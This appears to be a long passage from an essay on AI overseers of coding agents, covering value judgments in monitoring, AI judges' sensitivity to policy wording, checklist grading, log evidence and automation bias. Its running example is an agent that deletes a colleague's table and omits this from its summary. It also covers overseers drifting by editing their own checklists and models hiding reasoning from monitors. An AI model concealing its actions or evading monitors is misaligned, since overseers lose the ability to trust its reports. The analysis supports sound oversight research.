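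Hiding information from the overseer might reduce the problem. Douglas considers a similar measure for the pathologists, who could examine the slides without knowing which rats had received dioxin. A tendency to call borderline slides harmless would then affect treated and untreated rats alike, provided both groups had about as many borderline slides. In the dioxin study, however, higher doses caused visible liver damage, and most of the borderline slides came from rats given those doses. A company could likewise remove agents' names from their transcripts. But if one agent produces most of the incomplete records, a fixed way of reading them will still favor or harm that agent.

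Douglas limits her argument by holding that wanting a conclusion to be true is never evidence for it. Values matter only in deciding which mistake to risk, so they make little difference where a mistake is very unlikely. If a log plainly shows which agent ran a command, the overseer can report it without weighing the harm a mistake could do. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that a critic's objections succeed against some versions of the inductive-risk argument, but maintain that inquiry still involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

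An AI overseer that reports probabilities can avoid this problem more fully than the pathologists could. Having seven experts reread the slides is slow and expensive, but an overseer can repeat its analysis under a different assumption in minutes. It could report a 3% chance if the agent saw half the list and a 12% chance if it saw all of it. A human would then know that the assumption matters at a 10% threshold. If the figures were 3% and 4%, the assumption would not matter at that threshold.

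Reporting the effect of doubtful assumptions works only for assumptions that someone has noticed, and even those soon become too many to test together. Ten assumptions with two options each produce 1,024 versions of the analysis. Reporting probabilities still requires a threshold, since nobody can read a number for each of ten million transcripts, but humans can set it in advance. Reporting probabilities therefore lets humans make the last value judgment, and reporting the effect of doubtful assumptions lets them make some of the earlier ones, while the overseer still makes the rest.

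### What to look for, when to stop and what to leave out

Choosing what to investigate involves values, but Rudner did not rely on this point. Defenders of value-free science could reply that scientists choose a problem before the scientific work begins. That reply is less convincing for an AI overseer, which keeps choosing what to examine throughout an investigation and so determines which facts reach the human.

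*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, holds that evaluation is "never neutral" because it depends on choices about what to measure, which prompts to use and which contexts to include. This is true, but some of these choices matter much more than others. If a team has a rule against deleting tables with active connections, the overseer knows from the rule to check the connection log, and the choice of what to measure is mostly technical. If the team has asked only whether the agent behaved acceptably, the overseer must first decide what could make its behavior unacceptable. The overseer might check the agent's permissions and never find out whether anyone lost work.

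Deciding when to stop gathering evidence also involves weighing consequences. The dioxin study had 50 female rats at each dose, which Douglas notes was too few to detect a 1% increase in cancer. Finding "no effect" at the lowest dose could therefore mean that dioxin was harmless at that level or that the researchers had used too few rats. Similarly, if an agent misbehaves in 1% of its sessions, an overseer that examines 50 of them at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

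*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much testing a clean result requires, using the same comparison of errors as the threshold formula. Its example is a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If the harm occurs in one trial in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 trials before relying on a clean result. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials requires 9,204, and one that occurs once in 10,000 requires 92,097. Current testing can manage 915 trials but not 92,097. A report that testers found no harm therefore means little unless it gives the number of trials and the rate of harm they were trying to rule out.

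The same reasoning applies to a single incident. Suppose another check would take an engineer 20 minutes and has a 2% chance of uncovering a violation. The check is worth doing only if missing the violation would be worse than losing 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) of the engineer's time. An overseer that skips the check has in effect decided that missing the violation would be less bad than that.

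Finally, an overseer has to leave things out of its report. Douglas points out that scientists take inductive risks when they discard data as unreliable, but an overseer can change how an incident looks by omitting facts that nobody doubts. In the case of the deleted table, the overseer might report that a team member asked for a cleanup, that the agent had permission to delete tables and that the table contained test data. Or it might report that the agent had listed the colleague's connection, deleted the table four minutes later and left this out of its summary. A human would probably excuse the agent after reading the first report and blame it after the second, although neither contains a false statement or a thick word.

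The human can reduce this risk by listing facts that every report must include, such as who lost data, what the agent had seen beforehand and what it told the team. The human then makes part of the selection. But the list will cover only the kinds of harm the human thought of, and the overseer must still judge whether anything else is worth mentioning.

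## Experiments that separate factual findings from judgments of violation

Checking a rule's factual conditions and then applying the rule can give a different result from asking someone whether the rule was broken, as *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found when it tested this on people. Rules with factual conditions, such as the one protecting tables opened in the past week, seem to avoid many of the problems above because the AI overseer only has to check the conditions, but using them this way assumes that the two methods give the same result.

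### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote a dress code, a policy on school meals, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. The pet code, for instance, prohibited dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. Recognizing the features didn't require specialist knowledge or a guess about someone's intent.

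For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and had 20 people in each of two groups judge every item. One group answered only questions about features, such as whether a dog was large, and did not know that a code existed. The researchers then applied the rule mechanically, counting a violation whenever someone reported any of the three features. The other group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

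The mechanical method produced more violations under all four codes, even though the two methods should agree, since any one of the features is enough to violate the code. The share of people who found a violation in an item differed between the methods by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The methods gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but 3.5% of the comments. Each test had a 5% significance threshold, so chance alone could explain the figure for comments. Significant differences were more common among contentious items, on which at least a fifth of the people asked about features disagreed with the rest. The methods differed significantly on 63% of the contentious meals.

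One possible explanation is that people who had read the code knew more about the situation. A skirt may seem short for an office but not for a party. The researchers therefore asked a third group about the features and gave them some context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Results based on this group's answers still differed significantly from direct judgments. For meals and pets, the context made no significant difference, and for comments it raised the share of items on which the methods differed from about 4% to 10%.

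The researchers suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when they judged violations. Wrongly calling a dog large does no harm if the question is only about its size, but wrongly finding a violation could make someone lose their pet. On this account, the labelers were responding to inductive risk. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but it did find that people reported 11 of the 12 features less often when judging violations, which fits the explanation well. People were less likely to call a dog large, as well as being more willing to excuse large dogs. Some of this may have been for consistency, since someone who has just decided that a dog can stay has a reason not to mark it as large.

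### Which answer is right?

The result is a problem for any plan in which an AI overseer finds the features and a human-written rule then determines whether there was a violation. Suppose a team's handbook says that an agent must report a deletion if it is large, affects someone else or is hard to reverse, and the overseer checks each incident for these features. If the team members resemble the people in the experiment, they would find fewer violations by judging the incidents themselves than the overseer and the rule would find together. Even if the overseer described every incident accurately and a human wrote the rule, the outcome would differ from the human judgment that the fact-norm split was meant to preserve.

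A defender of the split could reply that the mechanical answer is correct. The code bans large dogs, so people who let a fairly large dog stay are failing to apply it, and the benefit of the doubt can easily turn into favoritism. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should establish the facts before reaching a verdict. They treat direct judgments as the target because automated systems of this kind are supposed to reproduce people's decisions.

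The better method depends on what the rule is for. A rule against deleting customers' data may need strict application, because a missed violation is much worse than a false alarm. The author of a dress code probably expects some leniency and may have made the code stricter to allow for that. Choosing the method is a decision about norms, so a human should make it.

The problem is also smaller for some rules than for others. "Large" and "high in sugar" are matters of degree, and the methods usually differed more on contentious items. Rules with yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a log shows that someone opened a table in the past week, should be mostly unaffected, while a rule against "inadequate" testing or "misleading" summaries would be affected much more.

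Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested how well the models predicted direct judgments. Models trained on the mechanical labels were less accurate and wrongly predicted violations more often. Their accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

Those models were tiny by current standards, and they had to learn each code from labels on 2,000 items. A current language model can read the code itself, so we can infer little about today's overseers from the size of the loss. But even a system that perfectly predicted people's answers about features would find more violations than people do when they judge violations directly.

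The experiment has other limits. Its 3,373 participants were crowd workers in the United States and Canada, and their answers had no consequences for real pet owners. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so an ordinary collection would probably contain fewer borderline cases. Trained reviewers working under a real policy might show a smaller gap, or a larger one if they have to face the people they judge.

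### How AI judges respond to a policy's wording

More recent experiments have tested AI judges, which are models that grade other systems' output or conduct, on norms that people wrote down. (Unwritten norms are harder. In *NormGym*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), where a newcomer has to work out a community's hidden rule from how others behave, the best model completed its task without a violation only 55.3% of the time.)

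In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five AI judges a safety policy and transcripts of agents' work, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. They then changed the policy but kept the transcripts the same. Four of the judges were small, inexpensive models that companies might use for routine monitoring, and the fifth was the larger GPT-5.6-sol.

In one test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, "any violation" became "clear and significant violations". Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Across the five judges, all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should under a more lenient policy.

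This is encouraging for the fact-norm split, because a human who sets the threshold controls the verdicts. It also means that "unsafe" is a poor candidate for a finding of fact, since so many verdicts depended on the threshold. The percentages would probably be lower in ordinary work, because half of the transcripts that Weng and colleagues drew from the benchmark used in this test were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the whole benchmark.

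In another test, the researchers changed a policy's wording but kept its meaning. Three annotators had to agree that each new version preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other aspects. One rewrite only moved the exceptions from the clauses they qualified to a separate section at the front. For three of the four small judges, this changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, beyond the share that changed when the researchers reran an identical prompt. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge repeatedly called its conduct unsafe. The verdict changed to safe when the researchers moved an exception unrelated to the case.

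For the three judges affected by moving the exceptions, changing the threshold altered five to eight times as many verdicts as moving them did. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The smaller effect is still serious. In a company with 10,000 incidents a year, 6% would be 600 verdicts that depended on the layout of a document.

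The larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, did better, changing no more verdicts when the policy was reworded than when the same prompt was run again. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts involved clear cases and policies with the same meaning. But those changes probably reflect the model's ordinary randomness, since they were no more frequent than changes on repeated runs.

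A judge whose verdicts hold up when one policy is reworded may not be as consistent under another policy. Of the small judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording the first policy and the most affected by rewording a second one. A company therefore needs to test an overseer on the company's own policy. It could write several versions of the policy with the same meaning, have the overseer judge each incident under all of them, and escalate the incidents on which the verdicts differ.

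### Are AI judges too strict?

If AI judges check features without giving the benefit of the doubt, they should find more violations than people do. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) seems to fit this prediction. It used two AI judges to decide whether a model's advice followed a country's customs, such as the Indonesian custom of not opening a gift immediately. Three people labeled a sample of the advice using the same information as the judges. One judge disagreed with 15 of the 105 human labels and was stricter in 13 of those cases. The other disagreed with 14 and was stricter in 12, so the judges were stricter in about 86% of all disagreements.

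The numbers are small, and some disagreements may concern the same piece of advice, because all three people labeled the same 20 of the 65 pieces. The labels included "partially aligned", so a stricter label did not necessarily mean the judge had found a violation.

More importantly, Arif and colleagues compared people with AI judges on the same question, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues, in the experiment with the four codes, compared people's answers to two kinds of question. The AI judges might be strict because they treat a question about a norm as a feature check, or because they notice more faults than people do.

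An experiment that put both kinds of question to both people and AI judges could distinguish these explanations. The invented figures below show how many incidents each would label as violations:

| | Answers about features, with the rule applied mechanically | Direct judgments of violation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 25% |
| AI judge that gives no benefit of the doubt | 40% | 40% |
| AI judge that notices more faults | 55% | 40% |

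Both AI judges find violations in 40% of incidents when asked directly, so that question alone cannot distinguish them. The first judge reports the same features as people do but makes no allowance for doubt in its verdicts. A company could correct it by explaining how bad a false accusation would be. The second judge makes the same allowance for doubt as people do but lists more faults, so it needs examples of what people consider too minor to count.

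*The Culture Within* supplies only the direct judgments. There is some evidence that models distinguish the two kinds of question. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) gave models scenarios about demographic groups in both descriptive and normative form. In 36% of the scenarios, one model, Qwen3-32B, treated the groups as equal in one form and as different in the other. That study did not ask whether a rule had been violated, but *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) did. It found that models' judgments, like people's, depended on a rule's purpose as well as its text, which would be surprising if the models only checked features.

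Other comparisons with human judgment differ on whether AI judges are stricter or more lenient than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge rejected 15% of the legal answers that people accepted, but accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models gave answers on a Polish legal exam higher marks than the human examining committee did, and largely overlooked the legal weaknesses that the committee noticed.

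The direction can vary even when the task is the same. Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, asked four AI judges whether responses by language models were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and compared the verdicts with experts' labels. With detailed instructions, the judges made these errors:

| AI judge | Acceptable responses it rejected | Violations it missed |
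|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 252 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 195 | 198 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 153 | 229 |
| Fanar | 16 | 318 |

The contrast was even greater on 711 borderline responses that the experts had labeled "partially aligned". GPT-4o-mini classed 62% of them as violations and Fanar only 9%. Giving the judges four examples brought these two closer together but did not change the order of the four judges from strictest to most lenient.

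A general bias toward finding violations is therefore unlikely. Strictness seems to depend on the judge and the task, and high agreement with people can hide it. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The judges in *The Culture Within* agreed with people at nearly the same rate, but most of their disagreements went in one direction. A company that tests an overseer should count false accusations and missed violations separately.

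### Turning a norm into a checklist

Developers had begun to break norms into factual-looking questions before most of these tests were run. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method OpenAI used to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and answer harmless ones. Earlier methods had asked an AI to choose the less harmful of two responses, which left the AI to decide what counted as harmful. OpenAI's researchers wanted humans to specify more of the norm.

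They started from a written policy on how the chatbot should respond to each type of request, and broke it into yes-or-no propositions. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, that it says the chatbot cannot comply, and that it is judgmental. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The total score for a response was then

total score = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

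Each φ is a feature of the response, usually the probability of one proposition, and each w is its weight. The researchers generated four responses to each request, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. The policy determined how these should rank, and a fitting procedure adjusted the weights to make the total scores follow that ranking. Humans therefore decided, through the policy, which responses were better, and the grader judged the propositions.

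The researchers needed only 518 human-labeled responses, which they used to improve the grader's instructions. In a human evaluation, the resulting chatbot avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and answered 97% of harmless requests. A chatbot trained on human ratings avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 85% of harmless requests.

Breaking up the norm made this chatbot less strict than the one trained on human ratings. This is the opposite of what happened with the four codes, but the two results are compatible. The human ratings originally included too few examples of bad refusals, and the first chatbot trained on them refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The researchers added more such examples before making the comparison. OpenAI's method also used a weighted sum, so a single doubtful feature did not necessarily decide the result.

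The propositions were not purely factual either. The word "judgmental" both describes and evaluates, so the grader had to make a small value judgment whenever it applied the word. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits behavior that people can divide into easily judged propositions, and that it would be harder to use for something like the quality of an essay.

Grading by checklist, or rubric, has since become common. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys the move away from single overall scores, and *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, bases its yes-or-no criteria on OpenAI's approach. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa* that judging one criterion is simpler than judging everything at once. Judging criteria separately may also prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others.

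Combining simpler verdicts doesn't necessarily produce the judgment a person would make. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that dividing a rubric into parts did not consistently increase agreement between AI and human graders. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), AI judges that assessed whole answers were more accurate on two sets of questions, while judges that checked each claim separately did at least as well on a third.

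### Who controls the checklist?

The closest AI counterpart to the experiment with the four codes is *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, by Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026). In one of its tests, an AI judge assessed answers that human annotators had found faithful to their source documents. The judge passed 81% of them when it could reach a verdict in its own way. It passed only 41% when it had to go through ten yes-or-no questions and fail an answer for a single "no". It passed 75% when the same ten checks were written as a paragraph to consider together.

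Most of the added strictness therefore came from the way the checks were combined. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, independently of the others, only about 60% of good answers will pass all ten. The same buildup of errors may explain part of the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found. If people wrongly report each of three features 5% of the time, the mechanical rule will wrongly flag about 14% of innocent cases. But the combining rule cannot explain why people reported the individual features less often when they were judging violations.

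The seemingly technical choice of combining rule can matter more than the wording of the checks. In another test, an AI judge graded reports on the security of cloud computing systems. With one set of AI-written checks, allowing a report to fail one check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. Under the fact-norm split, a human should decide how many failures to tolerate.

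The content of the checks also matters. In the same security task, checks written by a person passed 96% to 98% of correct reports, while checks written by an AI passed 2% to 8%. The AI had included requirements that were not in the task, such as advice on fixing the problems. When Asgari and colleagues asked an AI to review the human's checks for gaps and ambiguity, it added similar requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

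AI review could also make a checklist too lenient. One checklist included a question, learned from human labels, about whether a report had covered every real weakness, and the AI deleted it as vague. The judge had caught every report that left out a risk the checklist's author had not anticipated, but after the deletion it caught only 8% to 25% of them. An overseer that edits its own instructions can make the norm substantially stricter or more lenient, even if each edit looks sensible.

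Agreement between AI judges would not reliably reveal such a change. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an AI rewrite the parts of rubrics on which five AI judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but they came no closer to human experts. On two other sets, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with the experts clearly improved.

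Human verdicts provide a better test. A team could judge 100 incidents directly, run the overseer's checklist on the same incidents, and see where the results differ. It could then change the checks, the rule for combining them, or its own view of what the norm should be. Asgari and colleagues tested a similar safeguard for later revisions, which compared each revised checklist with human-labeled examples and protected the checks derived from human labels. In the security task, nine out of ten checklists that would otherwise have drifted stayed within five percentage points of their original performance.

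## Human judgment on a record made by an AI

Comparing an overseer's verdicts with human ones is a good test only if the humans reached theirs independently. In everyday use under the fact-norm split, the human verdicts would not be independent, because people would judge the norm after reading the overseer's report. Even someone with excellent judgment can decide badly if the report is incomplete or slanted. Appeals courts face a similar problem, and American law has two rules that help.

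### Separate findings and stated reasons

Under Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who tries a case without a jury must state findings of fact separately from conclusions of law. The same rule contains the clear-error standard, which an appeals court can apply only if it can tell which parts of the decision are findings.

An overseer that followed this rule would have to list its findings: the agent deleted a table at 2:06 p.m., a colleague had been connected to it since the morning, and the instruction was to "clean up the staging database". It could not report that "the agent recklessly deleted a table it had no authority to touch". Any opinion about recklessness or authority would go under a separate heading.

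Even tidy findings can come from an interested party. Trial judges sometimes ask the winning side's lawyers to draft the findings, as the judge did in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*. The Supreme Court criticized judges who copy such drafts word for word, but held that even copied findings are reviewed only for clear error. An overseer could likewise copy an interested party's account by taking its timeline from the agent's own summary, so its report should mark every finding that rests only on the agent's account.

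Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court can uphold an agency's decision only on grounds the agency itself relied on. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was supervising the reorganization of a utility company whose managers had bought shares while the plans were pending. The commission refused to let them convert those shares into shares of the new company because it thought earlier court decisions forbade such purchases. The Supreme Court read those decisions differently and sent the case back, without considering whether other grounds could have justified the refusal. The commission then reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganizations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

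Appeals courts may uphold a trial judge's correct result for a reason the judge never gave. The stricter rule for agencies suits an AI overseer better. Suppose the overseer blames the right agent, but only because it misread a time zone, and a different log confirms the finding. A reviewer who upholds the finding on the better evidence would decide this incident correctly but leave the faulty reasoning in place for the next one. Under *Chenery*, the reviewer would send the finding back, which would give someone a reason to fix the error.

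The overseer would have to record its reasons when it makes the finding, because a language model can easily produce a new justification later. Even the original reasons may not be what led to the finding. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' explanations do not always match their underlying reasoning. *Chenery* offers little help, since courts ordinarily judge an agency by its stated reasons and don't question officials about private ones. But if the overseer inferred concealment from the agent's silence about the table, the company can test that reason directly by adding a mention of the table to the agent's summary and running the analysis again. If the overseer still finds concealment, the silence was probably not the real reason.

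### When can a log support a finding?

Even a well-organized report depends on the quality of the logs behind it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test of whether a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about particular events. The record must have labels that tie events to the legally relevant category, such as "protected data", and must include the relation on which the answer depends, such as who authorized an action or where information came from. An ordinary log of actions, times and permissions may contain neither.

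In one of Janssen's examples, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the traders. Even a tamper-proof log cannot show whether that happened if it lists only the read and the send.

The deleted table raises similar problems:

| Question | What an ordinary log shows | What the record also needs |
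|---|---|---|
| Did the cleanup agent delete the table? | A login ran the command at 2:06 p.m. | A link between the command and one agent's session |
| Was someone using the table? | A connection was open | A label showing whether a person or a backup program opened it |
| Did the agent have authority to delete it? | The login had permission to delete tables | Who gave the instruction, what it covered and whether it was still in force |

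The team could fill some of these gaps with little effort by giving each agent its own login and storing each instruction with the commands that follow from it.

Even with better records, somebody must still apply norms to decide what the instruction to "clean up" covered, and no record can contain the answer until they do. Labels can also hide such decisions. Someone who labels a backup program's connection as "use" is applying the team's rule, but a later reviewer will see the label as part of the data. Humans should therefore define the labels in advance, and the record should show who or what applied them.

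Janssen excludes evaluative questions, such as fairness, from the test and accepts that a record can pass it and still be incomplete or dishonest. The test is stricter than a court would be. Under it, a record without the necessary labels and relations can support a suspicion but not a finding. Yet if the timing makes it 90% likely that the cleanup agent ran the command, a judge in an ordinary civil case could find that it did. The test is therefore more useful for designing logs than for rejecting findings. Janssen has planned an experiment but has no results yet. Expert panels would answer the same questions from a plain log, a log with relations, or a log with both relations and labels. If the panel with the plain log did as well on questions about relations as the panel with both additions, the test would be wrong or trivial.

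### How much of the record does a reviewer need?

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much AI judges miss without the relevant evidence. They used seven public benchmarks and three judges, the most expensive costing 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. A "blind" judge received a system's output, sometimes with the user's question. An "informed" judge also received the material the output was supposed to follow, such as source documents or instructions. The model, prompt and scoring were the same for both.

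In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate. A judge that could not see the passages found nothing wrong in three runs. When the same judge could read them, it found that one gave a price per square foot.

On a benchmark that tests whether claims follow from their sources, judges without the sources had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7%, where 50% is chance. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. With the sources, the same judges scored 77.5% to 79.5%.

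A human who reads only that "the agent removed unused tables, as instructed" is in the same position as a blind judge. The exact percentages may differ for people, but people also cannot notice that a report contradicts a log they have not seen.

Reviewers may not need the whole log. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the informed judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced that ability by 2 to 5 percentage points. Requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms by about 14%, and stating the requirements that the output had to meet cut them the most. A correct summary was a poor substitute for the source, since on news articles, judges given only a reference summary did no better than blind judges.

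These measurements are more reliable than the theory behind them. Kumar and colleagues wrote down detailed predictions beforehand, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their numerical targets.

Selecting the relevant tenth of the source is harder in oversight than in these experiments, where it was the part closest to the claims under review. If the overseer leaves the list of active connections out of its report, a search for passages close to the report's claims may miss it. A reviewer therefore needs some evidence chosen by a fixed rule, such as every log entry about the deleted table from that day.

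### Less evidence of why an agent acted

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is often the best evidence of what an agent knew or intended. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

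One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

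In the case of the deleted table, the record would still show that the agent listed the active connections and deleted the table four minutes later, but there might be nothing in between to explain why. The overseer would have to infer the agent's intent, and under the split, a human would be expected to defer to that inference with very little evidence to check it against.

### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

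Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result: following incorrect advice and missing problems the machine did not flag. Both matter here because an AI overseer can make a false finding or leave out a true one.

Researchers documented the bias in aviation long before today's AI systems existed, and later studies looked at AI advice in other fields. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2019 study by Green and Chen that compared people's predictions of reoffending with and without an AI risk assessment. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammogram cases, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Wrong advice reduced the share of correct ratings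 from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Recent figures look much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, and in 38, about 7% of all assessments, they abandoned a correct answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point cadets with the general public on identifying airplanes, reports rates of 3.9% and 9.0% for its two samples.

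The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, whereas the mammogram figures cover only cases with wrong advice. The 7% therefore does not mean that automation bias has nearly disappeared. The pathology experts had also committed to an answer first, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance.

Motivation and effort also seem to matter. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker when experts did realistic work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An engineer who has the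 expertise may still lack the time if the queue of escalations is long.

Replacing the AI with a human investigator would not necessarily help. The paper on falsified findings describes an older medical experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label.

### Judging from an AI's account

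Worledge and colleagues tested something closer to the fact-norm split. A court can enter a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. Defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases at Los Angeles County's main trial court, so usually no one challenges the evidence, as in AI monitoring. Court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case file, which averages about 55 pages. In an audit of 188 cases where the court had granted default judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

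The researchers built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and links its recommendation to passages in the file. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where students would otherwise have had to search many documents.

This is good evidence that an AI can find facts for a human who then checks them. But the requirements were specific, such as stating the date of the last payment in the complaint, and researchers could score the answers. Students may also have followed wrong recommendations in some cases, even though their average was higher.

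The citations probably mattered. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance but can reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

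A summary can also change the tone of the evidence. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize product reviews and news interviews, and found that 21.86% of the summaries differed from the original in sentiment. In the interview summaries, the most common change was from negative to neutral. The models were small or old, and the researchers assumed, but did not test, that such changes affect readers. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared 27 models and found that their news summaries often framed events more than human-written ones did, through what they emphasized or left out. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites 2025 research in which AI-written content changed what people chose to buy.

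None of these experiments asked people to judge whether conduct was acceptable. A company could test this with its own reviewers by giving three groups the same 100 incidents. The first group would read the original records, the second the overseer's findings with links to the evidence, and the third those findings plus the overseer's opinion about the norm. The company would not need a correct answer for each incident. If the first two groups reached different verdicts, the overseer's choice of facts would be influencing the judgment. If the overseer's opinion swayed the third group, telling reviewers to give it no weight would not be enough, and the company should hide the opinion until they have decided.

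### Automation bias in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is the only psychological bias the Act names.

They doubt that the duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on the right party. It falls on the provider, which builds the system, but the bias occurs at the organization that uses the system, where workload and incentives can make it worse. That organization must assign competent people to oversight, but it does not share the duty to enable awareness. Breaches are also hard to prove, because a court would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided. This is especially hard to know for norms, on which careful people often disagree.

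Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, because reviewers who know about it may still lack the time to open a log. An overseer of a company's internal coding agents would probably not count as high-risk, so for most such companies Article 14 is a useful example rather than an obligation.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, takes a stricter position. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns that a decision is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the regulator wants organizations to presume automation and apply safeguards accordingly. Under the fact-norm split, most findings of fact are already automated in this sense. The danger is that the judgment about the norm also becomes automated while everyone believes a human made it.

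### Separate tasks or shared ones?

One response to automation bias is to stop asking people to supervise a machine that is doing their own task. Supervisors' attention fades, and they lose skills they no longer practice. Their presence may also persuade an organization to use a system it would never trust alone, so a nominal human check can be worse than open delegation. On this argument, a court should break its work into smaller tasks and give each one entirely to a person or a machine, with AI transcribing hearings or organizing files, for example. Where human and machine work cannot be separated, the court should deliberately choose one or the other, even if that means keeping AI out.

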